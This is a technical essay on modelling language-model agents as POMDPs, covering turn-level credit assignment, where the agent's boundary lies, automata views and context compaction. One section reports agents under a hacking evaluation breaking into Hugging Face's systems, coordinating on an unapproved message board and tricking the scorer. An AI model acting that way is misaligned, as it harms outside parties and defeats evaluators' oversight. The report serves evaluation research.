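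The learning method is then close to a bandit method, although the problem isn't a bandit problem. The method can still teach an agent to react to what it observes. Suppose an agent always runs the diagnostic once and then patches a module at random, so it follows the reading half the time. It will have followed the reading in 80% of its successful attempts. If it learns to imitate only its successful attempts in each round, it will follow the reading 80% of the time after the first round, 94% after the second and 98% after the third, without being told which turn mattered.

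Tool results also create practical problems for the token version. The training program has to avoid treating the tool's text as something the model chose. Cheng and colleagues use a mask $m_{t,j}$ for this, which is 1 for tokens that belong to the agent's action and 0 for everything else:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \sum_j m_{t,j}\, \hat{A}_{t,j} \log \pi(y_{t,j} \mid o_t, y_{t,<j})$$

Some frameworks store a conversation as text and split it into tokens again for training. The second split may differ from the first, which can move the boundary between an action and the text around it, or give the action the wrong probability. Compaction causes another problem, because the model's next input no longer extends the old text. A record of separate turns avoids both problems if it keeps the exact tokens the model received and wrote.

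### Credit for a trajectory and credit for a turn

Credit assignment means working out which actions in a trajectory caused its final reward. To assign credit to turns, a training program needs two estimates at each turn. $V(s)$ is the expected return from the current state if the agent carries on with its present policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ now and then carries on. The advantage of the turn is the difference,

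$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

and the program applies it to every token the model wrote in that turn.

An agent has to find a bug that is in either module A or module B. This example ignores any penalty for running diagnostics. Half the time, the agent patches a module at once and succeeds with probability 0.5. Otherwise, it runs the diagnostic once and then patches the module the reading indicates with probability 0.9. Patching that module succeeds with probability 0.8 and patching the other succeeds with probability 0.2, so the value after a reading is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. The value at the start is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.74 = 0.62$.

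The advantage of running the diagnostic is therefore $0.74 - 0.62 = +0.12$, and the advantage of patching immediately is $0.5 - 0.62 = -0.12$. After a reading, the advantage of following it is $0.8 - 0.74 = +0.06$, and the advantage of going against it is $0.2 - 0.74 = -0.54$.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at a task where the bug is in A. Two succeed and two fail, so GRPO assigns an advantage of +1 to each success and −1 to each failure.

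| Attempt | Test | Advantage per trajectory | First turn | Second turn | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads "A", patches A | Passes | +1 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.20 |
| Reads "A", patches B | Fails | −1 | +0.12 | −0.54 | −0.20 |
| Reads "B", patches B | Fails | −1 | +0.12 | +0.06 | −0.80 |
| Patches A at once | Passes | +1 | −0.12 | none | +0.50 |

In each row, the last three columns add up to the reward minus 0.62. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so its values are on a different scale and the useful comparison is between signs. GRPO discourages the diagnostic in the two failed attempts, although running it was the right choice both times. In the third row it discourages both turns, although only the reading went wrong. It also rewards the guess in the last row as much as the careful work in the first. Over many attempts these errors average out, because diagnostics lead to success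 more often than guesses do.

The values in the table come from knowing the probabilities. A training program has to estimate them, and there are several ways to do it. *Turn-PPO* trains a critic that predicts the return at each turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a method that improves the critic's estimates after every step:

$$V_{\text{new}}(s_t) = (1-\alpha)\,V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)$$

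This moves the estimate for one state a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Other methods in the survey ask a second language model to judge each turn. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes another approach, which credits early turns for both the final outcome and their own results, such as the quality of a search. Scoring turns this way adds new rewards to the task, so any improvement may come from the extra information rather than better use of the original reward.

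### How many of the turns matter

An attempt divided into 50 turns may contain fewer than 50 choices that affect the outcome. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, call a state routine if the distribution of the final return is the same for every action the policy might take there, and critical otherwise. In their example of a coding agent, deciding whether the bug is in the parser or the optimiser is critical. Once the agent has decided to look at the failing tests, it hardly matters whether it runs the whole suite, runs one test or reads a saved log.

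Decision density, $\rho$, is the expected number of critical states in a trajectory divided by the number of turns. A routine turn is equally compatible with success and failure, so trajectory-level credit raises the probability of its action in some attempts and lowers it in others. These changes cancel on average but add noise to each update. A perfect critic removes this noise by giving routine turns an advantage of zero.

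Pernot and Retault compare the signal-to-noise ratio of the two kinds of update, meaning the size of the average update relative to its random variation. Under their assumptions, the advantage of turn-level credit grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ as they add routine turns to a fixed number of critical ones, where $\rho$ is the fraction of turns that are critical. If 5 turns out of 50 are critical, this factor is about 3.2. Errors in the critic add noise. If their variance is $\sigma^2$, the factor becomes $1/\sqrt{\rho + \sigma^2}$, so a poor critic removes most of the benefit however rare the critical turns are.

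They checked the result in an artificial environment where the agent must choose the right door several times, with a variable number of irrelevant choices in between. Turn-level credit gave a signal-to-noise ratio 17.4 times higher than trajectory-level credit when there were 50 irrelevant choices for each relevant one, and 2.3 times higher when there were none. The effect on learning was smaller. Trajectory-level training needed about 2.1 times as many steps as turn-level training with 50 irrelevant choices, and about the same number with none. These step counts leave out the extra attempts that the turn-level method used to estimate values.

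The theory predicts that length alone is a poor guide to when the unit of decision should matter for training, because a long task in which every turn is critical gives little reason to train a critic. But Pernot and Retault ran no experiments on language-model agents, and nobody has yet measured $\rho$ in one. Whether a turn is routine also depends on the policy, so the number of critical turns can change during training.

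### What step-level training has gained

Several systems for training agents are described as step-level, and most of their papers report large improvements. Few of the comparisons in these papers isolate the effect of dividing a trajectory into turns.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with four algorithms on maths, question answering, household tasks and shopping. On household tasks set in rooms that did not appear in training, GRPO raised the success rate from 3.0% to 74.6%, and in a simulated shop PPO raised it from 23.8% to 46.0%. These figures compare the model before and after training. All four algorithms ran in the same step-level framework, which can assign credit to tokens or to whole steps, so the figures don't show which way of assigning credit is better. *Agent Lightning* reports steady improvement on database queries, question answering with retrieval, and maths with a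 calculator. Since it gives every call in an attempt the same return, the improvement can't come from distinguishing good calls from bad ones. The formalism contributes a common data format there, which lets developers train many different agents with algorithms written for single responses.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses two sizes of decision at once. A high-level policy picks a subtask, and a low-level policy picks actions until the subtask is finished. One household task takes 29 actions but only four subtasks. The low-level policy gets a reward of 1 for completing its subtask, and the high-level policy gets whatever reward the environment gave during that subtask. A third policy keeps a short summary of progress, and all three share one language model.

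On unseen household tasks in the benchmark ALFWorld, this system reached 97–98% with three different models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the best earlier method for each reached 71–77%. On unseen tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, it scored 74–78, against 58–68 for the best earlier methods. But the system also had expert demonstrations that another language model had divided into subtasks and annotated with summaries. Zhen and colleagues report that imitating these demonstrations beat the earlier methods before any reinforcement learning. Removing any one of the summaries, the hierarchy or the reinforcement learning made the results worse. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from the demonstrations and the way the system organises its input, and a smaller part from assigning credit to single steps.

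A cleaner test comes from Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*. Their method, GiGPO, starts from the same group of attempts as GRPO and looks for states that occur more than once. It then compares the actions that the agent took from the same state. If $R_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, the step-level advantage is

$$A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \text{mean of } R \text{ over all visits to the same state}}{F}$$

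where $F$ is either the standard deviation over those visits or 1. The final advantage is GRPO's trajectory-level advantage plus $\omega A^S(a_t)$, with $\omega = 1$ in the experiments.

In the GiGPO paper's example, an agent on a page of search results clicks on the wrong item, goes back, clicks on the right one and succeeds. In another attempt, it goes to the next page of results and fails. GiGPO ranks clicking the right item first because the reward followed soonest, then clicking the wrong item, then going to the next page. The wrong click gets more credit than it should because the agent later recovered from it, but GRPO would have given both clicks in the successful attempt the same credit.

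The experiments used ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each method had the same models and training settings, with eight attempts per group. The table gives average success rates over three training runs. The GiGPO results are for the version that divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
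|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| PPO with a critic | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |

GiGPO gained 13 to 14 points over GRPO on ALFWorld and 7 to 8 on WebShop. Feng and colleagues emphasise larger WebShop gains of 9 to 11 points from the version with $F = 1$, but that version also changes how the method scales the trajectory's score. The extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute iteration. PPO did much worse than GRPO with the smaller model and slightly better with the larger one, which fits the warning about poor critics.

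GiGPO's improvement does come from the formalism, because the method uses no extra attempts, demonstrations or rewards. It adds only a claim about which moments in different trajectories count as the same state. When Feng and colleagues removed the step-level part, performance dropped, most of all on the harder tasks. Removing the trajectory-level part also lowered performance, so comparing single steps was not enough by itself.

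The claim about states is also the method's weak point. *TAPO* describes GiGPO as treating steps as comparable when the environment shows the same thing. In the debugging example, two agents might both have "A" as their latest output, but one has seen only that reading and the other had already seen "B" twice. The first should believe that the bug is in A with probability 0.8, and the second with probability 0.2. Comparing their patches as if they had faced the same choice would give misleading credit.

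Over 65% of states recurred in the ALFWorld runs, partly because an untrained agent wanders in circles. A coding agent's tool results are longer and more varied, so its states may recur less often. If none recur, $A^S$ is zero everywhere and GiGPO becomes GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states rather than identical ones, which would mean deciding which differences between two command outputs can be ignored.

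## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

A POMDP needs a fixed boundary between the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which responds to them. For a language-model agent, the boundary could enclose only the model, the model and its harness, or a larger system that also includes memory files and sub-agents (further model calls, each with its own context, that handle parts of the task).

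The formalism gives little help in deciding where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that the field has standard mathematical models of an environment, including the MDP and the POMDP, but none of an agent. The agent appears only as the means of solving the environment's problem. In practice, specifying the sets of actions and observations sets the boundary, because these are what cross it.

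### One debugging agent, three boundaries

Suppose the debugging agent has three extra features. The model asks a sub-agent to run the diagnostic and report the result, and the sub-agent misreports one result in ten at random. The model keeps a tally of the reports in a notes file. The harness allows three diagnostic runs per attempt and rejects further requests. Diagnostics carry no penalty here.

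If the sub-agent is part of the environment, a report names the right module with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. If the sub-agent is part of the agent, the observation is the diagnostic's own output, which is right with probability 0.8.

| | Model alone | Model and harness | Model, harness, notes file and sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Turns a context into text | Turns the results so far into executed calls | Also includes how the system keeps its tally and reads the diagnostic |
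| Observation | The context that the harness assembles | The sub-agent's report, or the contents of the notes file | The diagnostic's output |
| State of the environment | Location of the bug, notes file, runs used | Location of the bug, notes file | Location of the bug |
| A fourth diagnostic run | The environment refuses it | The environment allows it, but the agent never does it | The environment allows it, but the agent never does it |
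| Chance that a reading is right | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| Best possible chance of success | 0.83 | As close to 1 as one likes | As close to 1 as one likes |

Suppose the agent uses its three runs, patches the module that most reports name, and succeeds with probability 0.83. The choice of boundary doesn't change this success rate, but it changes how good the agent looks. If the agent is the model alone, its policy is optimal, because the limit on runs and the misreporting are part of its environment. If the agent includes the harness, the same behaviour is well short of optimal, because more runs were available. If it also includes the sub-agent, the agent misreads some of its own evidence.

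A team that can change only the model's weights has reason to treat the model alone as the agent, while a team choosing a harness has reason to include the harness. People who say that an agent made a mistake therefore need to specify what they count as part of the agent.

### A model policy and a harness policy

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, put the boundary around the model and the harness. They tested agents on scientific tasks such as identifying unknown ions in a solution. Their overall policy combines two parts:

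$$\pi_{\text{overall}} = f(\pi_{\text{model}}, \pi_{\text{harness}})$$

All three policies depend on the task prompt and the conversation so far, which do not include hidden facts such as which ions are present. The model policy determines which tokens are generated. The harness policy covers prompting, memory, tool-call routing and the order of steps. Tools are part of the environment.

This formula doesn't specify $f$. One way to fill it in is to let $g(h)$ be the context that the harness builds from the history $h$, and $\psi(y,h)$ the action that it carries out when the model writes $y$. Then

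$$\pi_{\text{overall}}(a \mid h) = \sum_{y\,:\,\psi(y,h)=a} \pi_{\text{model}}(y \mid g(h))$$

The sum covers every text that leads to the same action. The harness affects the policy through what the model sees and through what happens to its output. In the debugging example, the limit of three runs is part of $\psi$, which turns a fourth request into a refusal.

Because the tools are the same for every agent, experimenters can vary the model and the harness separately. Ríos-García and colleagues paired three models with two harnesses and attributed 1.5% of the explained variance to the harness, against 41.4% to the model's reasoning ability. But the two harnesses differed mainly in whether the model expressed a tool call in a stream of text or in a structured format, so the result is weak evidence about how much a harness matters when it blocks calls or selects different parts of the history.

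*Agent Lightning* treats only the model as the agent. The state is a snapshot of the whole running program, including its variables and its position in the code, and the model observes only the part that the harness puts in its input. In one example, a question-answering program has four main variables: the question, a search query, the retrieved passages and the answer. When the model writes the query, its input contains only the question.

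Partial observability can therefore come from the harness as well as from the outside world. Suppose a harness has stored ten diagnostic readings but passes only the latest to the model. If the agent is the model alone, the other nine readings are hidden from it, but if the agent includes the harness, it has those readings and does not use them.

Treating only the model as the agent suits training, because the training program can ignore how the harness built each input. But the harness is then part of the environment and affects its transition probabilities, so changing the harness creates a new environment. For example, a model trained with a limit of three diagnostic runs has had no practice in using a tenth run.

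### An agent that edits its own instructions

Some coding agents can edit a file of instructions that the harness loads at the start of each attempt. If this file is part of the agent, an action can change the agent's policy, whereas actions in an MDP change only the state.

The usual remedy is to put the file in the environment. If $x$ is the rest of the state and $m$ is the contents of the file, the full state is $(x,m)$, and writing to the file is an ordinary action that replaces $m$ with $m'$. The policy is then the model's fixed way of responding to what it reads. This works as long as some part of the agent stays fixed. If an agent could retrain its own model, the weights would also have to become part of the state, and the policy would be whatever process used them.

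A less obvious problem arises if the agent succeeds after a single reading and writes "always patch after the first reading" in its instructions. If the model follows that instruction on later attempts, it succeeds with probability 0.8, when it could have succeeded with probability 0.896 by taking three direct readings. This loss does not appear in $V^*$, because the Bellman equation for $V^*$ assumes the best possible action at every later step, and an optimal policy would ignore the instruction.

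To predict the damage, one needs the value of the policy that the model actually follows:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

This equation replaces the maximum with an average over the model's own choices. The decision problem also has to cover several attempts. If the return ends with the first patch, an edit that affects only later attempts can't raise or lower it.

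### A user who also acts

A user can change the world directly and know things that the agent doesn't. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents in this situation. In its telecom tasks, the agent has 13 tools, for actions such as looking up an account or enabling roaming. The user, simulated by a second language model, has 30, for actions such as reading the phone's status bar or turning off airplane mode. The agent can't use the user's tools, so it has to diagnose many faults by asking questions and fix them by giving instructions.

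The formal model is a decentralised POMDP, in which each player $i$ has its own actions $A_i$ and observations $O_i$, but the players share one state and one reward. An action is either a tool call or a message, and a message from one player becomes an observation for the other. The state contains both players' databases and a log of the whole interaction. In the telecom tasks, the reward depends on whether the fault is gone by the end.

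Whether the user will carry out an instruction depends on what the user has seen and been told, so the agent's belief is now sufficient only if it covers the user's situation as well as the phone.

If the user behaves according to a fixed policy, one can still treat the user as part of the environment. When it is the user's turn, the next state has probability

$$\Pr(s' \mid s) = \sum_u \pi_{\text{user}}(u \mid s)\,T(s,u,s')$$

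where $u$ is the user's action. The log in $s$ lets that action depend on the conversation. The agent then faces an ordinary POMDP, with the phone and the user's knowledge in the hidden state. This fits a benchmark in which the same simulated user meets every agent.

The description of an agent as facing a sequential decision problem fits less well if users adapt to the agent's policy. Barres and colleagues mention negotiating a subscription as a competitive case. If customers learn that an agent always gives a discount after a second complaint, more of them will complain twice. The probabilities for the user's next turn then depend on how the agent behaves in general, and the problem becomes a game.

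Even when the user's policy is fixed, treating the agent and the user as separate players helps to diagnose failures. In one experiment, success on a single attempt was around 20% lower when the agent had to guide a user than when it controlled all the tools and worked alone. The drop after moving the agent's boundary in this way suggests that communication and coordination were a large part of the difficulty. Some of it may have come from the simulated user, which had an error rate of 16%, including 6% critical errors. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34% of the telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 49%, though these models date from the first half of 2025 and newer ones may do much better.

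*MM-tau-p²* (2026) extends this kind of test to speech. The agent receives a transcript from speech-recognition software, so transcription errors become part of the observation function. The user can also introduce new constraints during the conversation. A POMDP can represent this by putting the user's full wishes in the hidden state from the start, but the designer has to anticipate what those wishes might be.

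### Several agents at once

In an MDP, the state does not change while the agent decides. This may not hold when several agents work in the same repository. Suppose the diagnostic prints "A", which gives a belief of 0.8 that the bug is in A. While the model writes its patch, another agent moves the faulty code to the other module with probability 0.25. The belief that the bug is in A should then fall to $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.65$.

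The longer the model takes, the more likely other agents are to change the environment in the meantime. A standard MDP does not represent how long an action takes. Semi-Markov decision processes include durations, but they still require the probabilities of what the other agents will do during that time.

In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that research on groups of language-model agents has neglected asynchrony, as when an agent receives new data from another before it has finished processing the last batch. They found only 22 works from 2022 to 2025 that explicitly modelled or discussed asynchronous interaction. For comparison, they cite a list of more than 1,400 articles on such groups.

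Many multi-agent systems have a central program that assigns roles, waits for each answer and combines the results. La Malfa and colleagues regard some of them as little more than methods of aggregating answers, such as majority voting. One can describe such a system as a single agent by drawing the boundary around the whole group. That description fits less well when members start, finish and send messages at their own times.

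A boundary around the group also makes it easy to assume that its members cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies failures of cooperation in a turn-based environment where agents are instructed to help and lose nothing by helping. A description that gives the group one policy can record such a failure, but it doesn't show which member withheld help.

La Malfa and colleagues raise another objection that is less damaging to the formalism. They classified about 110 papers on benchmarks and evaluations and found that most assumed a deterministic environment. They argue that no environment containing language models can be fully deterministic, because a model may give different outputs for the same input. But a POMDP allows for randomness. If the other models' policies are fixed, each agent can treat them as random parts of its environment.

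Training several models together is harder because, as one model learns, the transition probabilities for the others change. The simplest approach that *Agent Lightning* describes gives each model its own independent MDP, but this ignores how the policies depend on one another. The paper recommends multi-agent reinforcement learning or game theory as a more principled approach.

### The agent as an automaton

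The main rival description starts with the harness instead of the task. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the harness as a finite control program with memory. At each step, the program permits certain actions and the model picks one. A run produces a trace, the sequence of what the agent perceived and did. The program and its memory limit which traces are possible, and the model affects how probable each one is.

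What an analyst can prove depends on the memory that persists from one step to the next.

| Persistent memory | Type of machine | Example | Can an algorithm always decide whether the agent could reach an unsafe state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | Finite automaton | A booking program that fills in a destination, date and budget | Yes |
| A stack, which gives access only to the latest item | Pushdown automaton | A manager that delegates subtasks and resumes when they finish | Yes |
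| Unlimited files, readable in any order | Turing machine | A research agent that keeps adding to its notes and rereading them | No |

These answers apply to the model of the agent, so they also depend on whether that model describes the tools correctly. For an agent with unlimited files, an analyst can still get answers by limiting the length of the run or by analysing a simplified version with finitely many states.

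Suppose the harness in the debugging example permits a patch only after at least one diagnostic. Its control program needs three states: no diagnostic run yet, at least one diagnostic run, and finished. No path through these states contains a patch before a diagnostic, so this rule holds for any model. Rewarding the agent for passing the test doesn't guarantee this order, because a model may fail to learn the best policy.

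We can also use the automaton to calculate probabilities. If the model always patches after one direct reading and follows that reading 90% of the time, it fails with probability 0.26. But this calculation takes the model's choices as given, so it doesn't show whether a second and third reading would help, or how much they would be worth. Working out what the agent should do under uncertainty requires the beliefs and rewards of a POMDP.

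The two descriptions share much of their mathematics. To analyse a real agent, Koohestani and colleagues merge its detailed configurations into a finite set of abstract states. If the probabilities of the environment's responses are known, the result is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP with no choices left to make. If some responses are left open, the result is an MDP, and the analyst can calculate

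$$\sup_\sigma \Pr{}^{\sigma}(\text{the agent reaches an unsafe state})$$

where $\sigma$ is a rule for settling the open choices. In the Bellman equation, the maximum is over the agent's actions. Here the agent's policy is fixed and the supremum is over what the environment might do, so the result is a worst-case risk.

As with histories, merging configurations that permit different next steps can make the analysis wrong. An agent with no files and a limited context window has finitely many configurations. But with 100,000 possible tokens in each of 100,000 positions, there are $10^{500{,}000}$ possible contexts, so any usable model has to merge nearly all of them. Koohestani and colleagues also warn that their results hold only if all information relevant to control stays within the modelled memory.

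A theorem in the LessWrong post *Realizability for finite state reactive agents* shows which deterministic behaviours need only finite memory. The behaviour must produce one output for each input, must not depend on later inputs, and must require the agent to distinguish only finitely many kinds of past. Patching as soon as one module leads by two readings meets these conditions, because the agent needs to distinguish only leads of −1, 0 and 1 before it acts. Naming the leading module after any number of readings fails the last condition, because the lead can grow without limit.

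Researchers can also build an automaton from records of what agents did. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reduces each of twelve public datasets to an automaton with 7 to 43 states. These automata reproduce traces that weren't used to build them with a fitness score of at least 0.997 out of 1. That score alone is weak evidence, because an automaton that allowed any step to follow any other would also reproduce every trace. The paper also tries to predict the next step and coming failures, which is a stricter test.

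### Actions missing from the evaluators' model

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on a shared message board OpenAI had not approved. The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 also attributes the attack to the company's agents.

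According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents worked in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) between 7 and 13 July, and some of their work went into tricking the evaluation's scorer. The separate sandboxes suggest a separate decision problem for each agent. The state would be the contents of the agent's sandbox, the actions would be commands that affect it, and there would be no other players.

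The agents could exchange messages and affect systems outside the evaluation, so the evaluators' model had too few actions, states and players. This is a more serious error than a wrong probability. An evaluator who underestimates how often an agent will take a known action can correct the estimate by watching more runs, but no calculation with the model can show the risk of an action it leaves out.

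The automaton description would have had the same gap if its list of actions had come from the same design. But Koohestani and colleagues prove a result about shared memory that applies to this kind of failure. A group of agents with bounded memory has finitely many joint states if its members share nothing more, but the group can do anything a Turing machine can if they can all read and write a shared store that can grow without limit. Checking the safety of each agent separately would therefore not have covered what the group could do with a message board.

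## Whether the context window is an observation, a memory or a state

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Agent Lightning* describes each generation as a "stateless mapping" from an input to an output. The model's only information about an attempt so far is therefore in the context that the harness sends. Researchers call this context an observation, a history, a state, a belief or a memory. These terms imply different things about the context, and some of those implications are false for any agent whose harness shortens it.

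### Five names for the same text

| Name | What the context has to be | What this commits one to |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the environment, including the harness, shows the model on this turn | The model has no memory of its own, so its policy is $\pi(a \mid o_t)$ |
| History | Every observation and action so far | Nothing has gone missing |
| State | A description that fixes the probabilities of the next state and the reward | Nothing relevant is hidden from the model |
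| Belief | A probability for each hidden state | Histories that support the same probabilities produce the same context |
| Memory | A summary that the harness or the model updates after each turn | The new summary depends only on the old one, the last action and the new observation |

Szot and colleagues use the word "observation" and define a policy that takes only the goal and the latest observation. That description always fits if the agent is the model alone. But $V^*$ for a POMDP is defined for an agent that remembers every earlier observation. A model has no access to its previous context unless the new one repeats it, so it may be unable to achieve $V^*$.

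*Agent Lightning* also formally treats the model's input as an observation, although its introduction calls the same input the current state. *Trial and Error* (2024) uses the textbook formulation, in which the state is hidden and the policy depends on the history. That formulation holds until the context is first compacted.

*From Novice to Expert* (2024) calls its problem a POMDP but defines the system prompt and all past observations and actions as "the current state of the environment". If that text is the state, the agent sees all of it, so the problem is an MDP over histories, which is a legitimate model but not a partially observable one. Two attempts with the same diagnostic readings are then in the same state, even if the bug is in A in one attempt and in B in the other.

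The word "belief" is usually too strong. In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) give their agent a "belief state" made up of the user's query, a description of current progress, the actions already tried at this stage, the available actions and some saved observations. They acknowledge that it is not a probability distribution over hidden states.

"Memory" is the most accurate name for an agent with compaction. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, call such a memory an agent state. If $z_t$ is the memory at turn $t$ and $U$ is the update rule, then

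$$z_{t+1} = U(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

The agent chooses its action from $z_t$ alone. Both a correctly computed belief and a window of the last few observations and actions fit this definition.

The harness could avoid this recursion by saving the full transcript and writing a fresh summary from it on every turn. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a session with 800,000 tokens of history, producing one summary of 100,000 tokens would cost $13 at Claude Fable 5's prices and take about 26 minutes. Most deployed agents therefore keep the transcript in storage but carry only the compacted text forward, so each compaction builds on the one before.

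### Three conditions that people call partial observability

Ma and colleagues write that, under partial observability, an agent has only "a bounded window of its interaction history" and partial observations of its environment. These two limitations are separate, and people confuse a third with both.

Suppose the debugging agent runs the diagnostic three times and reads "A", "A", "B". The "B" cancels one "A", so its belief in A is 0.8 and it should patch A. Three things can still go wrong.

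- The world hides the location of the bug. Even an agent that remembers all three readings and reasons perfectly will fail with probability 0.2.
- The harness drops the oldest text, leaving only the last reading. The agent then holds a probability of 0.2 for A and patches B, which is the wrong module with probability 0.8.
- All three readings are in the context, but the model gives too much weight to the last one. It also patches B.

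An agent that lost two readings fails as often here as one that ignored them, so the difference doesn't show in their success rates, though it usually does in their logs.

| Condition | Is the fact in the full transcript? | Is it in the context of the failed call? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world hides it | No | No | Gather more information |
| Compaction removed it | Yes | No | Write a better summary, or let the model reread the transcript |
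| The model doesn't use it | Yes | Yes | Train the model, or present the same facts differently |

A summary may also misstate the fact. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) warns that summaries introduce new errors just when the agent has the least room left to notice them. Anyone investigating a failure therefore has to compare the summary with the transcript.

The POMDP describes the first condition. To describe an agent that has lost readings, one has to add a memory limit to the standard POMDP. If the model ignores text in its context, the standard POMDP can already describe the problem as a suboptimal policy, since the history contains the evidence.

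Calling this last fault partial observability suggests that the agent needs more information. A developer might then make the agent run the diagnostic more often, which lengthens the context and may make the model even less likely to use the information already in it.

Text in the context is available to the agent even when the model fails to use it. If moving the three readings to the end of the context makes the model patch A, the agent had the information all along, whereas no rearrangement of the text would reveal which module really contains the bug. One could still say that text a model can't use might as well be hidden. Tirmazi and colleagues define an "effective context window" in this spirit, as the length beyond which a model's reasoning gets unacceptably bad. This is a sensible guide to when a harness should compact, but it doesn't determine what information the agent has.

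### What an agent loses without full recall

To predict how an agent with a given memory will perform, one can follow the hidden state and the memory together. Sinha and Mahajan show that this pair is Markov even if the memory alone is not:

$$\Pr(s', z' \mid s, z, a) = \sum_{o\,:\,U(z,a,o)=z'} \Pr(s', o \mid s, a)$$

The sum covers every observation that would turn the old memory $z$ into $z'$. If the memory holds only the last reading, an agent that runs the diagnostic three times succeeds with probability 0.8, the same as after one run. With all three readings in memory, it would succeed with probability 0.896. An agent that keeps only the last reading, and is told to wait until one module leads by two readings before patching, would never patch, because it never sees a lead greater than one.

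Poor memory also changes which policies are best. Suppose that, unlike in the original example, the agent can try again after a failed patch, but compaction removes every trace of the failure. The context looks the same each time, so an agent that always responds to the same text in the same way keeps patching the same module and succeeds with probability 0.5. An agent that chooses between A and B at random needs two patches on average. With a turn counter, the agent could alternate between them and need only 1.5 on average, the same as an agent that remembers everything.

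Sinha and Mahajan give general examples showing that random choices can beat fixed ones and that a policy that changes over time can beat one that doesn't. An agent with a correct belief gains nothing from either. They describe the search for the best policy with an insufficient memory as a problem in decentralised control, even though there is only one agent. The agent at each turn is like a separate decision-maker that can't share everything it knows with the others. Standard MDP methods that treat the memory as a state may therefore miss the best policy.

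This loss can occur even in a fully observable environment. *On learning history-based policies for controlling Markov decision processes* (Patil, Mahajan and Precup, 2024) constructs an MDP with four states, one of which carries a large penalty. If the agent sees only one bit computed from the current state, no policy based on that bit alone can keep it out of the penalized state. But each action has only two possible results, so a bit that distinguishes them is enough for an agent that knows where it started and keeps track of its state. Similarly, a coding agent that receives only the changes after each edit can work out what the file now contains if the original is still in its context, but not after compaction has removed it.

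### Which summaries lose nothing

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, call a sufficient summary an information state. Its two conditions, which must hold for every history and action, are a slightly weaker form of the earlier one for merging histories into states:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid z_t, a_t]$$

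$$\Pr(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \Pr(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

The full history must not improve predictions of the reward or the next summary beyond what the current summary allows. If both conditions hold, the best policy that uses the summary does as well as the best policy that uses the full history.

In the debugging example, the note "two A, one B" meets both conditions, while the last reading alone meets neither. The harness can also delete some text without harm. If it removes the "B" and one "A", the remaining "A" gives the same belief of 0.8, but dropping the oldest readings first removes both "A"s and leaves only the "B".

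One advantage of a tally over a belief is that the agent can keep it without knowing how accurate the diagnostic is. If the accuracy were 0.65 instead of 0.8, the belief in A would be 0.65, but the tally would still be "two A, one B". Subramanian and Mahajan (2019), in *Approximate information state for partially observed systems*, object to belief states because an agent can't compute them without knowing the model of its environment. Subramanian and colleagues give an example from machine maintenance, where the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then are sufficient. An agent can record both without knowing how fast the machine wears out.

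A sufficient summary is minimal if nothing can be left out without loss. The full history is sufficient but far from minimal. If the bug must be in A or B and the diagnostic's accuracy is known, even the tally contains more than the agent needs, because the difference between the number of readings for A and for B gives the same belief.

Smaller summaries depend on stronger assumptions about what could happen later. If the user reports after compaction that the first diagnostic run was faulty, one "A" reading and one "B" reading remain, so the belief in A should fall to 0.5. The agent can't make this correction because the tally doesn't record which reading came first. The tally was sufficient for the original POMDP because that model didn't include such a report.

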